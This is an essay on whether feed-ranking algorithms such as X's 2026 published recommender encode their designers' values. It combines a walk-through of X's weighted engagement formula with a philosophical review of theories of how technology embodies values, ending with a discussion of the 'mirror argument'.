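# Do Algorithms That Learn to Serve a Designed Objective Encode Their Designers' Values?

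## How a ranking algorithm gets its objective

A ranking algorithm, also called a recommender system, chooses and orders the items each user of an online service sees, such as the posts in a social media feed or the clips on a video site. On the large social platforms, the system scores each post for each user and puts the posts with the highest scores first. People at the company decide what goes into the score, and so give the system its *objective*, the quantity they want it to maximize. A statistical model then learns from users' recorded behaviour which posts will serve that objective.

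Does a system of this kind encode the values of the people who set its objective? They chose what to maximise and could have chosen something else, which suggests that it does. But nobody at the company picks the individual posts, and a model trained on the behaviour of millions of strangers may reflect the strangers more than the company. A related question is whose interests the objective serves, because a firm, its users and the wider society can want different things from a feed. Both questions depend on which parts of a feed people decide and which parts come from the data. Social media feeds are the natural case to examine because they have the longest record and because X, formerly Twitter, published much of its ranking code during 2026. The *designer* of a feed is whoever chooses its objective, whether that is an engineer, a manager or the firm as a whole.

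### From a pool of posts to a sorted feed

When a user opens the app, the company's servers first gather candidates with a rougher method, because a large platform holds far too many posts to examine each one closely. X (2026) explains in the public notes to its code that its candidates come from a store of recent posts by accounts the user follows and from a search through everyone else's posts. The search represents the user's history and each post as lists of numbers, and picks the posts whose lists best match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code X released in August 2026, X starts with a few thousand candidates, keeps 50 after scoring and shows the user 35.

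Next, a model estimates the probability that this particular user will respond to each candidate post in various ways, such as liking it, replying to it, reposting it, following its author, or muting, blocking or reporting. Recorded behaviour like this, along with viewing time, is called *engagement*. The model learns from past cases in which the company knows what the user did. The usual training method gives each estimate a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the estimated probability if the action happened, and minus the logarithm of one minus that probability if it did not. If the model estimates a 6% chance of a reply, the penalty is 2.81 when the user replies and 0.06 when the user does not. Over many cases, the average penalty is lowest when the estimates match the true frequencies, and nothing in this stage treats a reply as better than no reply.

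That judgement enters when the system combines the predictions into a single score:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The company chooses a *weight* for each predicted action, which sets how much that action counts. The weighted sum is the post's score, the expected value of the weighted engagement from showing this post to this user. The system sorts the candidate posts by score.

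Some invented numbers show how much depends on the weights. Suppose a given user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it, while for post B the chances are 4% and 6%. With both weights at 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.10, so A comes first. Now raise the weight of a reply to 10. A scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20, B scores 0.04 + 0.60 = 0.64, and B wins easily. The order flips as soon as the reply weight passes 1.2. The user, the posts and the predictions have stayed exactly as they were. (Doubling both weights would change nothing, since only their ratio affects the order.)

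The last step is retraining, in which the company trains the next version of the model on records of what users did with the posts they saw. These records are a skewed sample because posts that were never shown collected no likes or replies. With a reply weight of 10, the next batch of data will contain more posts like B and fewer like A. X also deliberately restricts some of the evidence. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian report on the August code, notes that a complaint or a block affects ranking only if the post reached the person through the home feed. A group that opens a post from a link in a chat and reports it together should therefore not affect its ranking.

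### What the published formulas contain

Outsiders had seen a formula of this kind before. In December 2021 Ben Smith of The New York Times, in *How TikTok Reads Your Mind*, described a leaked internal document that explained TikTok's ranking to the company's own staff. It contained a simplified formula:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

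P is a predicted probability, E an expected amount of time and V a weight. The document also gave the formula's purpose as adding daily active users by getting people to come back and stay longer. Twitter published its own version in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted the high weight on predicted negative feedback, and that Twitter had already updated the file once since releasing it.

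X's release of 20 January 2026 replaced much of the machinery behind the 2023 formula. Earlier ranking models relied on hand-made features, meaning quantities that engineers had picked out as useful for predicting users' behaviour. X replaced these with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from xAI's language model Grok-1. The transformer bases its predictions on the user's history of likes, replies and shares. X said it had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". It kept the weighted sum of predicted actions, and people still choose the weights.

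PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital advertising, found that in January the repository contained fifteen predicted actions but no values for those weights, no training data and no trained model. A reader could not tell whether a like counted for 0.1 or 10. The release of 15 May added a small trained model and code for placing advertisements, but X's notes still gave the formula without the weights. *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), a close reading of the May code, counted 22 predicted signals and found that X kept the weights as settings that staff could change on the live system without retraining the model.

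The numbers came on 13 August. X's head of product, Keith Coleman, told TechCrunch that people would be "fairly shocked" at what the company was releasing, in an interview that Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* excerpts. The main weights, which Antipov and the marketing agency Foreground Digital, in *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), both took from the code, were these:

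| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or share by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

X's August weights count a reply ten times as much as a like, the same ratio as in the invented example, so post B would score 0.32 and post A 0.10. The negative weights can reverse that order. If the user also had a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting B, which is high for a report, B's score would drop by 0.234 to 0.086, below A's.

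Each weight in the table multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it, according to an explanation X added to the code on 14 August. Reports, according to the same explanation, are on average more than a thousand times less likely than likes. If the average probability of a like is *p*, likes add 0.5*p* to the average post's score and reports subtract less than 0.234*p*, so reports affect that score less than likes do, despite their weight of −234. Much of the press read the weights as a measure of how much X cares about each action. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) repeated Business Insider's summary that a copied link is "worth around 20 points", forty times a like. Others divided 234 by 0.5 and claimed that one report cancels 468 likes.

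Foreground Digital reports, paraphrasing another comment in the code, that the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how often the action happens. Each weight therefore combines a judgement of the action's value with a correction for its rarity. Outsiders cannot fully separate the two without knowing how often users take each action, so a large weight alone is poor evidence that X values the action highly.

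The weights also change. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's running commentary on the code, Mick traces the weight on "not interested" from −43.2 in August through four changes to −55.72 in early December 2026. Although the penalty grew in absolute terms, it shrank from 86.4 likes to 78.7 because the weight on a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708.

### What people set and what the model learns

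The weights are the clearest human decision in the system, but the list of predicted actions comes first, because the formula can count only what the model predicts. In October 2026, X's owner, Elon Musk, said the company was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether a user reads a post to the end, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). The August formula already included viewing time, but each predicted second had a weight of only 0.004, so 125 predicted seconds added as much as a like predicted with certainty.

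People also write the rules that adjust the score after the sum. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes several in X's code. An author's second post in the same batch keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%, which stops one account from filling the screen. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. A little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers can move up to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. A last step separates similar posts. None of these rules raises a feed's expected engagement, at least as the formula measures it. Somebody at X wanted variety, or a chance for newcomers, and accepted a lower score to get it. A description of X's objective that covers only the weighted sum leaves out these choices.

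The model estimates the probabilities from patterns in the records, including patterns that no one at X has noticed. No engineer has to specify that a certain user replies to posts about cycling, or that posts with a certain tone draw replies from nearly everyone. The weights then determine how much each probability affects a post's position in the feed. If quarrelsome posts get more replies, a high reply weight will move them up the feed, whether or not anyone thought about quarrels when choosing the weight.

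Some parts of the system fall on both sides of this line. The company selects the training data, but users produce the behaviour in it. People decided to keep spam out of recommendations, but X relies partly on Grok, a trained model, to recognise it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* adds that the spam filter for strangers' posts is broad and will catch some innocent ones, while the rules for accounts the user follows are more lenient. Someone judged that wrongly hiding a stranger's post does less harm than wrongly hiding one from an account the user follows.

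This account relies on code that X chose to publish. The January notes, as PPC Land quotes them, described the code as "representative of the model used internally" apart from some changes for scale. Outsiders cannot inspect the servers to confirm that the live feed uses the same numbers.

### Four parties to a feed

Platforms build their formulas from engagement largely because they can record it immediately for every user and every post. They would also like to know things that are harder to observe, such as whether the user was glad to have seen the post or will still be using the service next year. Engagement serves as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of one that matters but is hard to measure. A proxy can mislead, and how badly depends on whose interests it is supposed to track.

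At least four parties have a stake in the ranking, and X's code reflects the interests of each. Engineers want a fast system that they can test and adjust. X's model scores each post independently of the other candidates, so the servers can reuse a pool of scored posts for three minutes instead of computing a new one at every refresh. The firm wants revenue. After the ranking, a separate program can reorder ordinary posts so that advertisements appear only beside content that advertisers will tolerate. Users want posts they find worth their time, and they have some direct control because they can mute words and block accounts. Filters apply those choices before the posts are scored.

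Society is the hardest of the four to find in the code. It includes people who never open the app but live with its effects on elections, the news or their children's schools. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* mentions one rule written for such people, a filter that keeps certain posts out of recommendations to comply with Brazilian law on the country's 2026 elections. The formula has no term for them because it counts only the viewer's actions.

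## What it means for a technology to embody a value

The people who set the weights for X's feed decided that a predicted reply should count for as much as ten predicted likes. Whether the feed embodies their values depends on what it takes for any manufactured thing to embody a value, which philosophers of technology disagree about. Their examples have mostly been bridges, dikes and guns. Their definitions apply fairly well to software, though some are hard to apply to a feed that keeps learning from its users.

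### The case for neutrality

Many people know the view that technology is value-neutral from the American gun lobby's slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended this view in full in a 2014 chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's collection *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*. His thesis is that "Technological artifacts do not have, have embedded in them, or contain values."

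Someone can hold that technology is value-neutral and still grant that it makes an enormous moral difference. *Artifacts and affordances* (Tollon, 2021) retells an example from the philosophers Peterson and Spahn, who describe a weak form of neutrality. A terrorist presses a button on a suitcase that may or may not contain a small atomic bomb. Ten million people die if the bomb is there, and nobody dies if it isn't. The bomb therefore affects how we judge the terrorist's act, but it does not follow that the bomb has a value of its own.

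Pitt's thesis is stronger. He defines a value as a person's or group's endorsement of some preferred state of affairs, an endorsement that moves them to act. A bridge can't endorse anything, so on this definition it can't contain a value. He challenges anyone who disagrees to point to the value in the engineering drawings. They could point to the clearance height, but that is a number, much like the depth of the roadbed. On the finished bridge, they could point only to stone and pavement. The same challenge applies to X's code, where someone could point to −234, the weight for a report. But that number also reflects how rare reports are, so nobody can infer a judgement from it alone.

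Pitt knows that his definition of value nearly settles the matter by stipulation, and he puts more effort into the weaker claim that if artefacts could contain values, they would contain far too many. Every decision in making a product involves somebody's values, and a large product takes thousands of decisions by people in design, management, production and marketing. His university's football stadium might stand for the president's pursuit of prestige, the alumni's pride or the players' hopes of a professional career. If it embodies all of these at once, Pitt thinks, we learn nothing by saying that it embodies values. X's feed raises the same problem, because its code has weights, discounts for repeated authors and a spam filter that is stricter with strangers, and different people probably chose them for different reasons.

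He also suspects the motives of people who deny that technology is neutral, since "the machine made me do it" is a convenient excuse. If a car's brakes fail and the car hits a child, the fault lies with the owner who skipped the inspection, or with whoever made or checked the brakes.

### Winner's bridges and Miller's reply

The best-known case against neutrality is the political theorist Langdon Winner's 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, which describes about two hundred low overpasses on Long Island's parkways. Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s on, had them built too low for buses. According to Winner, he did so to keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who depended on buses, away from the beaches. If Winner is right, the overpasses kept excluding people without anyone having to turn them away. Winner also believed that some technologies require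 a certain kind of politics whatever their designers want, and his main example was nuclear power.

The bridge story may well be false. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, traced it to Robert Caro's biography of Moses, which relied on interviews with an engineer and a planner, and concluded that the story is "counterfactual". He adds that it was the only immediately plausible case Winner offered of someone deliberately building politics into an object. Philosophers who still use the example tend to treat it as a hypothetical about a planner who did build a bridge to keep buses out. The hypothetical is enough to challenge Pitt's view, because the bridge would keep buses out whatever its present owners endorse, but it is poor evidence that planners often succeed in building politics into objects.

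Winner's bridges also show that one example of a technology can embody a value that the technology in general does not, since most overpasses don't exclude anyone. Similarly, X could replace every weight in its ranking feed and keep the same servers and model, so a value that comes from the weights belongs to its current feed, not to ranking feeds in general.

The most direct answer to Pitt is Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2020), who reconstructs his argument in three steps:

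1. If artefacts embody values in more than a trivial sense, people must be able to identify those values from the artefacts.
2. People cannot do so.
3. Therefore artefacts embody no values, or embody them only trivially.

Miller rejects the first premise because a value can be present without anyone being able to find it. Some city benches have bars between the seats that stop homeless people from lying down, and the bars work better because most passers-by never think about them. He also replaces Pitt's definition of value with a broader one, in which a value is anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, according to how much people want them or how things ought to be. This definition allows objects to have values. It also seems to fit ranking algorithms, although X's formula, which ranks posts by expected weighted engagement, ranks them by desirability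 only if somebody meant it to.

Miller argues against the second premise, saying that people identify values by asking what a feature is for. He offers a sufficient condition: an artefact embodies a value if its function is laden with that value, it needs certain physical features to perform the function effectively, and those features have no other reasonable justification. The bars on the bench clearly meet this condition.

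X's reply weight does not clearly meet the condition, because commercial reasons or the rarity of replies could explain it. The boost for little-known authors is a better candidate because it somewhat reduces engagement, but the company may only want new authors to keep posting. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a feature that fails it may still embody a value, and whether most of a commercial feed does so remains undecided.

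Miller answers the remaining charge, triviality, by arguing that values in artefacts last. If the Moses story is true, the bridges went on excluding people long after racial segregation stopped being respectable. The New York subway's builders gave little thought to wheelchair users, and making the whole system accessible now would mean digging much of it up. Old software can be nearly as hard to change, because the people who understood it have left.

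Feed weights fit this answer badly because X keeps changing them. Old weights still have some influence through the records used for retraining, but this presumably fades as new records replace the old ones.

Pitt suspects that people call technology value-laden to excuse its users, and Miller responds that calling it neutral can excuse its makers just as easily. At the Nuremberg trials, Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, presented himself as a man who had dealt only with technical matters.

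### Designed for a value, and good at serving it

Pitt wanted to see a value in the thing itself rather than in somebody's head. In *Can technology embody values?* (2014), a chapter in the same collection as Pitt's, Van de Poel and Kroes try to say when a value is in the thing. They start from the idea that if something is valuable, people have reason to respond to it favourably, for example by protecting it, admiring it or using it with care.

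Having a reason to protect something does not show that it is valuable. Someone who has promised a vase to a friend has a reason to protect it, even if it is ugly and worthless. That reason comes from the promise, not from any value in the vase. Philosophers call this the problem of the wrong kind of reasons.

Designers' intentions and a technology's actual effects are both unreliable evidence of the values the technology embodies. If a kind engineer designs a useless medical device, we have reason to admire the engineer's motives but not the device. If a self-driving car kills someone in freak circumstances, those circumstances may be the cause, so the accident alone does not show that the car is unsafe.

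Van de Poel and Kroes therefore separate three things. The *intended value* is what the designers meant the artefact to serve. The *realised value* is what people's use of it actually serves or harms. The *embodied value* lies between them, and they define it roughly as follows:

> An artefact embodies a value V if its designed properties can serve V, in suitable circumstances, because someone designed it for V.

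The "because" matters, since a device meant to be safe does not embody safety if it turns out to be safe only for reasons unconnected with its design.

V also has to be a *final value*, something worth having for its own sake. Van de Poel and Kroes doubt that usefulness alone is a value, because a knife that cuts well doesn't give anyone a reason to cut anything. Hardly anyone thinks the replies and viewing time a feed generates are worth having for their own sake. A designer who maximises them wants something further, such as users' enjoyment or the company's income, and the definition applies to that further aim.

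An artefact can embody a value that its actual use does not realise. A speed bump embodies traffic safety even if a racing club installs it on a track to make the driving harder. To find the embodied value in practice, van de Poel and Kroes suggest asking which value results when people use the artefact as its designers planned.

Separating the three kinds of value also helps in deciding what to fix when something goes wrong. If the design embodies the intended value but people misuse the technology, changing how they use it may be enough. If the design does not embody that value, someone has to change the design. If the harm comes from something the designers never considered, they need to add to the list of values they design for.

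Van de Poel has since tried the definition on four cases:

- Engineers design a **sea dike** to protect people from floods, and it does. It embodies safety.
- A **bread knife** can kill, but nobody designed it for killing. It does not embody the disvalue of killing.
- The designers of a **bad pacemaker** meant it to improve patients' lives, and it fails to. It does not embody well-being.
- A **recommender system**, designed to serve its customers, systematically helps to produce filter bubbles and echo chambers, in which people meet mostly views they already hold. Nobody intended this.

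The definition gives the results most people would expect for the dike, the knife and the pacemaker. It also applies to Winner's bridges, if his story is true. Moses would have intended to exclude people and chosen a height that did so, so the bridges would embody racism even though excluding people is not the function of an overpass.

### The filter bubble that nobody intended

The recommender is the hard case, and the one closest to a social media feed. Whether real feeds produce filter bubbles is an empirical question, but the puzzle arises as long as they could. Van de Poel identifies the disvalues at stake as disrespect and untruth. The designers didn't aim at either, so by the definition the system doesn't embody them.

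He admits that this may look mistaken. One remedy would be to drop the requirement that designers intend the value, but he rejects it because the bread knife would then embody killing. Artefacts would embody far too many values, because people can misuse almost anything.

Van de Poel's own answer relies on a duty that arises over time. Once a system systematically harms people, it is no longer enough that its designers don't intend the harm, and they must redesign it to serve the opposite, positive value. Until they do, he would say that the recommender fails to embody truth and respect, not that it embodies untruth and disrespect.

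This answer keeps the definition tidy, but saying that a recommender fails to embody truth is a weak criticism, because a bread knife also fails to embody truth. The criticism has force only because the recommender's designers had a duty to do something about truth and did not do it, so it depends entirely on that duty, and the point about embodiment adds little.

The comparison with the knife is also weaker than it looks, because a person who kills with a bread knife is misusing it, whereas the people in the filter bubble used the recommender exactly as its designers hoped. Van de Poel does not consider a middle position, which would drop the requirement of intention but keep that of proper use. An artefact would then embody whatever it systematically serves or harms when people use it properly. This would count the filter bubble against the recommender without counting killings against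 the bread knife.

The drawback is that petrol cars would embody pollution, which van de Poel and Kroes mention as an unintended effect of a car's design. Many people would readily accept that. But a value embodied in this sense need not be anyone's value, so a test of whether a feed encodes *its designers'* values has to keep some link to what the designers were trying to do.

The hardest problem is whether designers intend the effects they foresee. Suppose a company's staff discover that a high reply weight fills the feed with quarrels, but keep the weight at the next review because they want the replies. They now foresee the quarrels, but they may not intend them. Ethicists have long distinguished the harm a person aims at from the harm a person merely expects. This distinction matters a great deal here because companies review their feeds constantly and rarely stay ignorant for long.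 Van de Poel and Kroes set aside the philosophy of intention. They also say in a footnote that their conditions are sufficient for embodying a value and may not be necessary. Van de Poel's later verdict on the recommender depends on the conditions being necessary, and he treats them as necessary.

### Klenk's alternative

Michael Klenk, another philosopher of technology, proposes to explain how a technology embodies a value without referring to its designer. He raises two objections to the intention account, and Tollon endorses both.

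One problem is that the account fixes an artefact's value when it is designed. The designers' original intentions can't change, so an artefact can lose its value by ceasing to work but can never acquire a different one. Yet people often put old things to new uses. Klenk gives the example of portable cassette players, which some people adopted for listening to religious sermons.

Van de Poel has a reasonable reply to this. He counts it as redesign when users work out a new use for a thing and pass that use on to others, even if its physical parts stay the same. On that view, the value can change because design continues during use. The reply is even stronger for feeds, since the company can change the weights at any time.

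The other complaint is that intentions are hard to discover. A designer might choose wood because it is cheap, local or pleasant to touch, and the finished object will not reveal which. Documents sometimes help, as with TikTok's leaked explanation of its formula, which gave the aim as more daily active users. But they do not remove the difficulty, because two engineers can build physically identical objects and record different purposes for them.

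X's published code makes this easy to imagine. Suppose X designed the code to entertain people, and a university runs an exact copy to study polarisation. The two programs would embody different values even though their code is identical. Tollon concludes that the values then seem to be in the designers' heads, as Pitt said.

Klenk bases his own account on *affordances*, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what surroundings offer to a creature. A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting, so a surface that affords sitting to an adult may not afford it to a child, whose knees are lower. On Klenk's account, an artefact embodies a value if it affords people some ability, in given conditions, and there is reason to welcome or oppose their having it. An AK-47 makes killing easy, and there is reason to oppose that, so it embodies a disvalue whatever its designer wanted and even if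 nobody ever fires it. The embodied value can change if circumstances or people's abilities change.

One obvious objection is that nearly everything affords something terrible, as van de Poel argued with the example of a bread knife. Klenk himself gives the absurd example of a comic film in which a man spends years murdering his victim with a spoon. He replies that affordances come in degrees, which depend on how many people would gain the ability, how likely they would be to succeed if they tried, and how normal the circumstances are. By this test a spoon barely affords killing, but the bread knife is a less clear case because it makes killing fairly easy in any kitchen. Klenk also concedes that nobody is likely to define "normal" without relying on value judgements, so the people applying the test bring some of their own values to it.

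Tollon adds that affordances differ in *force*, meaning how strongly they invite an action. The British government changed workplace pensions so that employees had to opt out rather than opt in, and Tollon reports a 37% increase in participation among eligible private-sector workers. The change left employees free to save for a pension or decline one, but it altered how strongly the design invited each choice.

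Feeds work in a similar way. Anyone on X could look for a quarrel, but a ranking that puts one at the top of the screen invites people to join in. Tollon suggests that force could help explain what is wrong with recommenders that promote problematic content. The idea applies less well to complaints about posts the user never sees. A user who doesn't know what a filter bubble leaves out is hardly exercising an ability, even if one could say that the bubble affords a life without disagreement.

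### Systems that change after their release

When van de Poel extended the definition to AI systems, he had to account for parts that can change after they are built, unlike a dike, which stays more or less as its engineers left it. He describes AI systems as combinations of people, ordinary artefacts, the social rules that people follow, *artificial agents* and *technical norms*. Artificial agents are programs or robots that act with some independence and adapt to what they encounter. Technical norms are the coded rules that govern those agents.

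Because an artificial agent adapts, it can lose a value that its designers gave it. Van de Poel says that an agent *disembodies* a value if it embodied the value at first and then changes so that it no longer serves that value in normal circumstances.

An invented case shows how this could happen to a feed. A team gives replies a high weight because, in its tests, most replies came from friends talking to each other. The first version brings friends into conversation, so by the definition it embodies something like friendship. Over the next year, people who want attention discover that provocation gets replies. The company retrains its model on the new records, and the feed fills with arguments between strangers. The feed no longer embodies friendship, but someone who inspected only the weights the team set would miss the change because those weights are the same as before.

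On this account, an agent can lose a value without human involvement but cannot gain one that way, because embodying a value requires a designer with intentions, and van de Poel holds that artificial agents have none. The arguments between strangers are therefore only a realised disvalue. If the staff notice the arguments, like their effect on traffic and tune the next version to keep them coming, the feed begins to embody that disvalue. This asymmetry looks odd from the user's side, since the feed was already full of arguments before anyone at the company approved of them.

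Van de Poel makes a related claim about agents that represent moral notions explicitly and reason about them. If designers build such an agent top-down, from an ethical theory or a list of values, it will typically embody some of those values. If they build it bottom-up, so that it learns values from its surroundings, it embodies none at the start and may learn bad ones. A ranking model estimates the chances of clicks and replies and represents no moral notions, so it is not an agent of this kind. The reasoning still seems to apply to the part of the model that learns, because nobody designed the patterns it finds in users' behaviour, and they were therefore not designed to serve a value.

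People set the weights and the hand-written rules directly, unlike what the model learns, so a feed mixes designed and learned components. For van de Poel, a whole system embodies a value if it serves that value because of the components people designed for that purpose, even if other components are unrelated to the value. X's discount on an author's second and third posts could be such a component, if its purpose is variety. The discount sits outside the trained model, so retraining cannot change it. Van de Poel similarly proposes making some technical norms unchangeable so that a system cannot lose the corresponding values as it evolves. He also thinks people will have to keep monitoring and redesigning these systems for the foreseeable future.

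Applied to a feed built to maximise engagement, the accounts give these answers:

| Account | When an artefact embodies a value | A feed built to maximise engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt | Never, or only in a trivial sense | The people who chose the objective have values. The feed has none, or so many that mentioning them is uninformative. |
| Winner | When someone builds a social aim into it, or when it requires a certain political order | It has a politics if its designers used the ranking to favour or exclude certain people, or if such a feed cannot run without particular relations of power. |
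| Miller | At least when a value-laden function is the only reasonable justification for its features | It embodies values in any feature that has no other good explanation. Most of the weights remain undecided. |
| Van de Poel and Kroes | When it serves the value because someone designed it for that value | It embodies users' enjoyment, for example, if the designers pursued engagement for that reason and the feed delivers it. |
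| Van de Poel on adaptive systems | As above, for as long as the system still serves the value | It can lose that value through retraining. Harms it picks up from users are not embodied unless designers adopt them. |
| Klenk | When it gives people abilities that there is reason to welcome or oppose | It embodies good and bad values according to what it makes easy for ordinary users, whatever the designers wanted. |

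## Whose values an objective expresses

Most people who say that a feed carries its makers' values don't have a theory of embodiment in mind. They rely on a shorter argument:

1. To choose an objective is to rank some outcomes as better than others.
2. Whoever chose the objective could have chosen a different one.
3. The system's behaviour follows from that choice.
4. So the system encodes the values of whoever made the choice.

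Bernstein, Christin and colleagues (2023) argue in *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* that feeds already embed values because they encode notions of which content and behaviour are good. They think these values mostly concern the individual user's sense of agency, enjoyment and stimulation. Companies build their feed formulas from individual reactions such as likes, and judge proposed changes by how many people open the app each day or month, and how often. Platforms also add other considerations. Facebook, for example, surveyed users about particular posts and then trained models to demote posts that people would click on but dislike. Bernstein and colleagues regard most such additions as fixes for specific failures.

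The argument comes close to establishing its conclusion. It gives good reason to think that a feed encodes a goal somebody adopted, but it doesn't show whether that person values the results of pursuing it.

### Holding a value and adopting a goal

An engineer at a video site might think people watch too much video. Her job is to raise viewing time, and she is good at it and needs the salary. She ranks versions of the system by the hours of viewing they produce, but she doesn't believe the higher-ranked versions make anyone's life better, and she half suspects they make people's lives worse.

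To describe her properly, we need to distinguish held values, adopted goals and served interests. A *held value* is something a person believes to be good or important. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) uses the word this way, defining values as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". An *adopted goal* is something a person works towards, for whatever reason. A *served interest* belongs to whoever benefits from the work, even if nobody was trying to benefit them. The engineer has adopted the goal of increasing viewing time, which serves the site's shareholders, its advertisers and perhaps some of its viewers. Her held values include her family's security and, in conflict with that goal, less time in front of screens.

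If "better" means better for the purpose at hand, then she does rank some outcomes as better than others, and so does everyone who sets an objective. But Bernstein and colleagues define values as beliefs about desirable end states, and she has no such belief about viewing time. The argument looks stronger than it is because its opening premise is obviously true in the first sense, while most people take the conclusion to be about what she believes is desirable.

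The same gap affects the claim about enjoyment and stimulation. Bernstein and colleagues write that feeds reflect and promote their developers' values, but users are the ones who get the enjoyment and stimulation. A company that cared only about advertising income would also build its formula from likes and test each change on daily use. So their evidence suggests that feeds serve users' interest in being entertained, to the extent that users are entertained, but it does not show whether anyone at the company thinks entertainment is important.

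A better way to find out what people value is to watch what they do when two of their goals conflict. Facebook once used surveys of its users to train models that predicted which posts people would call good or bad for the world. Demoting the bad ones worked, but people then opened the app less often. Bernstein and colleagues report that Facebook cancelled the change. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan adds, in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that it launched a weaker version. Either way, Facebook gave up some of what its users had called good for the world to keep them coming back. That is fairly direct evidence of the company's priorities, but much weaker evidence about the staff who built the original models, since they presumably wanted them used.

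### Whether another objective was available

The large platforms have changed their objectives, which leaves little doubt that they could have chosen differently. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them. This filled the site with lurid thumbnails, and YouTube switched to expected viewing time. Facebook's 2018 formula counted a reshare 30 times as much as a like, and in 2020 the company cut the reshare weight to 1.5. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, gives figures for Twitter's 2023 formula that make a reply worth 54 likes. In August 2026 a reply was worth ten. Part of that drop may correct for how common each action had become, but probably not all of it.

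A more serious doubt is that competition leaves companies little room to choose their objectives. Narayanan thinks that a mainstream platform could not realistically offer only a chronological feed today, and Stray and colleagues point out that every recommender has to be useful to its operator by some measure. A company that ignores this will soon have to shut down its feed. Companies still choose among the remaining options, but the fewer they have, the less their choice tells us about their values. A baker who charges the going rate for bread has chosen a price, but nobody could work out from it what he thinks bread ought to cost.

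A designer also cannot stay neutral by declining to choose. Stray and colleagues give the example of a news recommender that should not promote false information. That rule excludes some articles but doesn't determine which of the remaining thousands to show, so the designer still has to say what a good selection would be. Showing the newest posts first is also a rule, and Narayanan notes that it too favours accounts that already have a large following. A designer might choose it because she sincerely wants to keep her own opinions out of the feed, but her choice would still help some people and not others.

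### The mirror argument

A serious objection to the claim that a feed's behaviour follows its designers' choice is that a ranking algorithm only gives users what their behaviour indicates they want. This might be called the mirror argument.

In its strongest form, the argument that a feed reflects its users' values rather than its designers' is that everything specific in the feed comes from the people who use it. The same code with the same weights shows one person herons and another tax law because they have done different things on the site. If the company replaced all its engineers tonight, tomorrow's feed would look much the same, but a different set of users would make it unrecognisable. The engineers can't say what is in a given feed without opening it, and they might well dislike what they found. If it is full of quarrels, that is because people like to quarrel. It would be immodest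 of the engineers to override what people click on and reply to, because they would be replacing the users' taste with their own.

X describes its system in similar terms, writing that it "relies entirely on the Grok-based transformer to learn relevance" from users' engagement. Narayanan sees the same outlook behind Facebook's design, based partly on leaked internal discussions. He imagines someone suggesting that the feed favour work-related posts during working hours. An engineer might answer that people may secretly want to goof off at work, and that if they do want posts about work, the algorithm will learn that without help. Versions of the argument have also appeared in American court cases over whether a feed is its maker's speech.

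The mirror argument is right that users account for the differences between one person's feed and another's. But it doesn't explain why the same person, with the same habits, gets a different feed when the weights change. X provided an unusually clear example of this in the summer of 2026.

A study published in August found that X's feed amplified posts at odds with users' stated values. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that this was no longer true, in a statement that appears in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He said the largest cause of people seeing ragebait, meaning posts that provoke angry responses, had been the part of the model that predicts replies, and that the company knew angry replies were bringing people more of these posts. So in July it gave the reply predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's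 post", which Bier said cut ragebait roughly tenfold.

He gave no data and did not say how X identifies ragebait, so we have only his word for the size of the drop. Simple arithmetic makes the direction easy to believe. Suppose a user has a 4% chance of replying to a stranger's provocation and a 1% chance of replying to a friend's holiday photo. Counting only replies, at the published weight of 5, the provocation scores 0.20 and the photo 0.05. Multiplying the friend's reply score by 15 raises the photo to 0.75, and any multiplier above 4 would have put it first. The user and the model's predictions about her haven't changed. Both rankings reflect her behaviour, but someone at X chose which one she would see.

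X's new feed depends on a person's decision that an angry reply to a stranger is not a request for more, since users' behaviour itself was the same before and after the change. A defender of the mirror argument could say that X merely corrected a misreading, because people who reply in anger don't want more of what angered them, and so the new feed gives users what they were asking for all along. That may well be true, but a defender who says so concedes that someone had to decide what the replies meant.

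X has continued to make decisions of this kind. By early December, on Mick's reading of the code, a reply between two accounts that follow each other had a weight of 20, four times the general reply weight in August. That is a smaller multiple than Bier's, so X may have reduced the boost or may calculate it differently. X also added labels for posts that push people to reply. Replies to these posts are user behaviour like any other, but according to X's description of the label, predicted replies to them no longer count in its ranking. Mick couldn't confirm that X had switched this on. Moon (2026), in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, reported a separate change that X made to comment sections in July.

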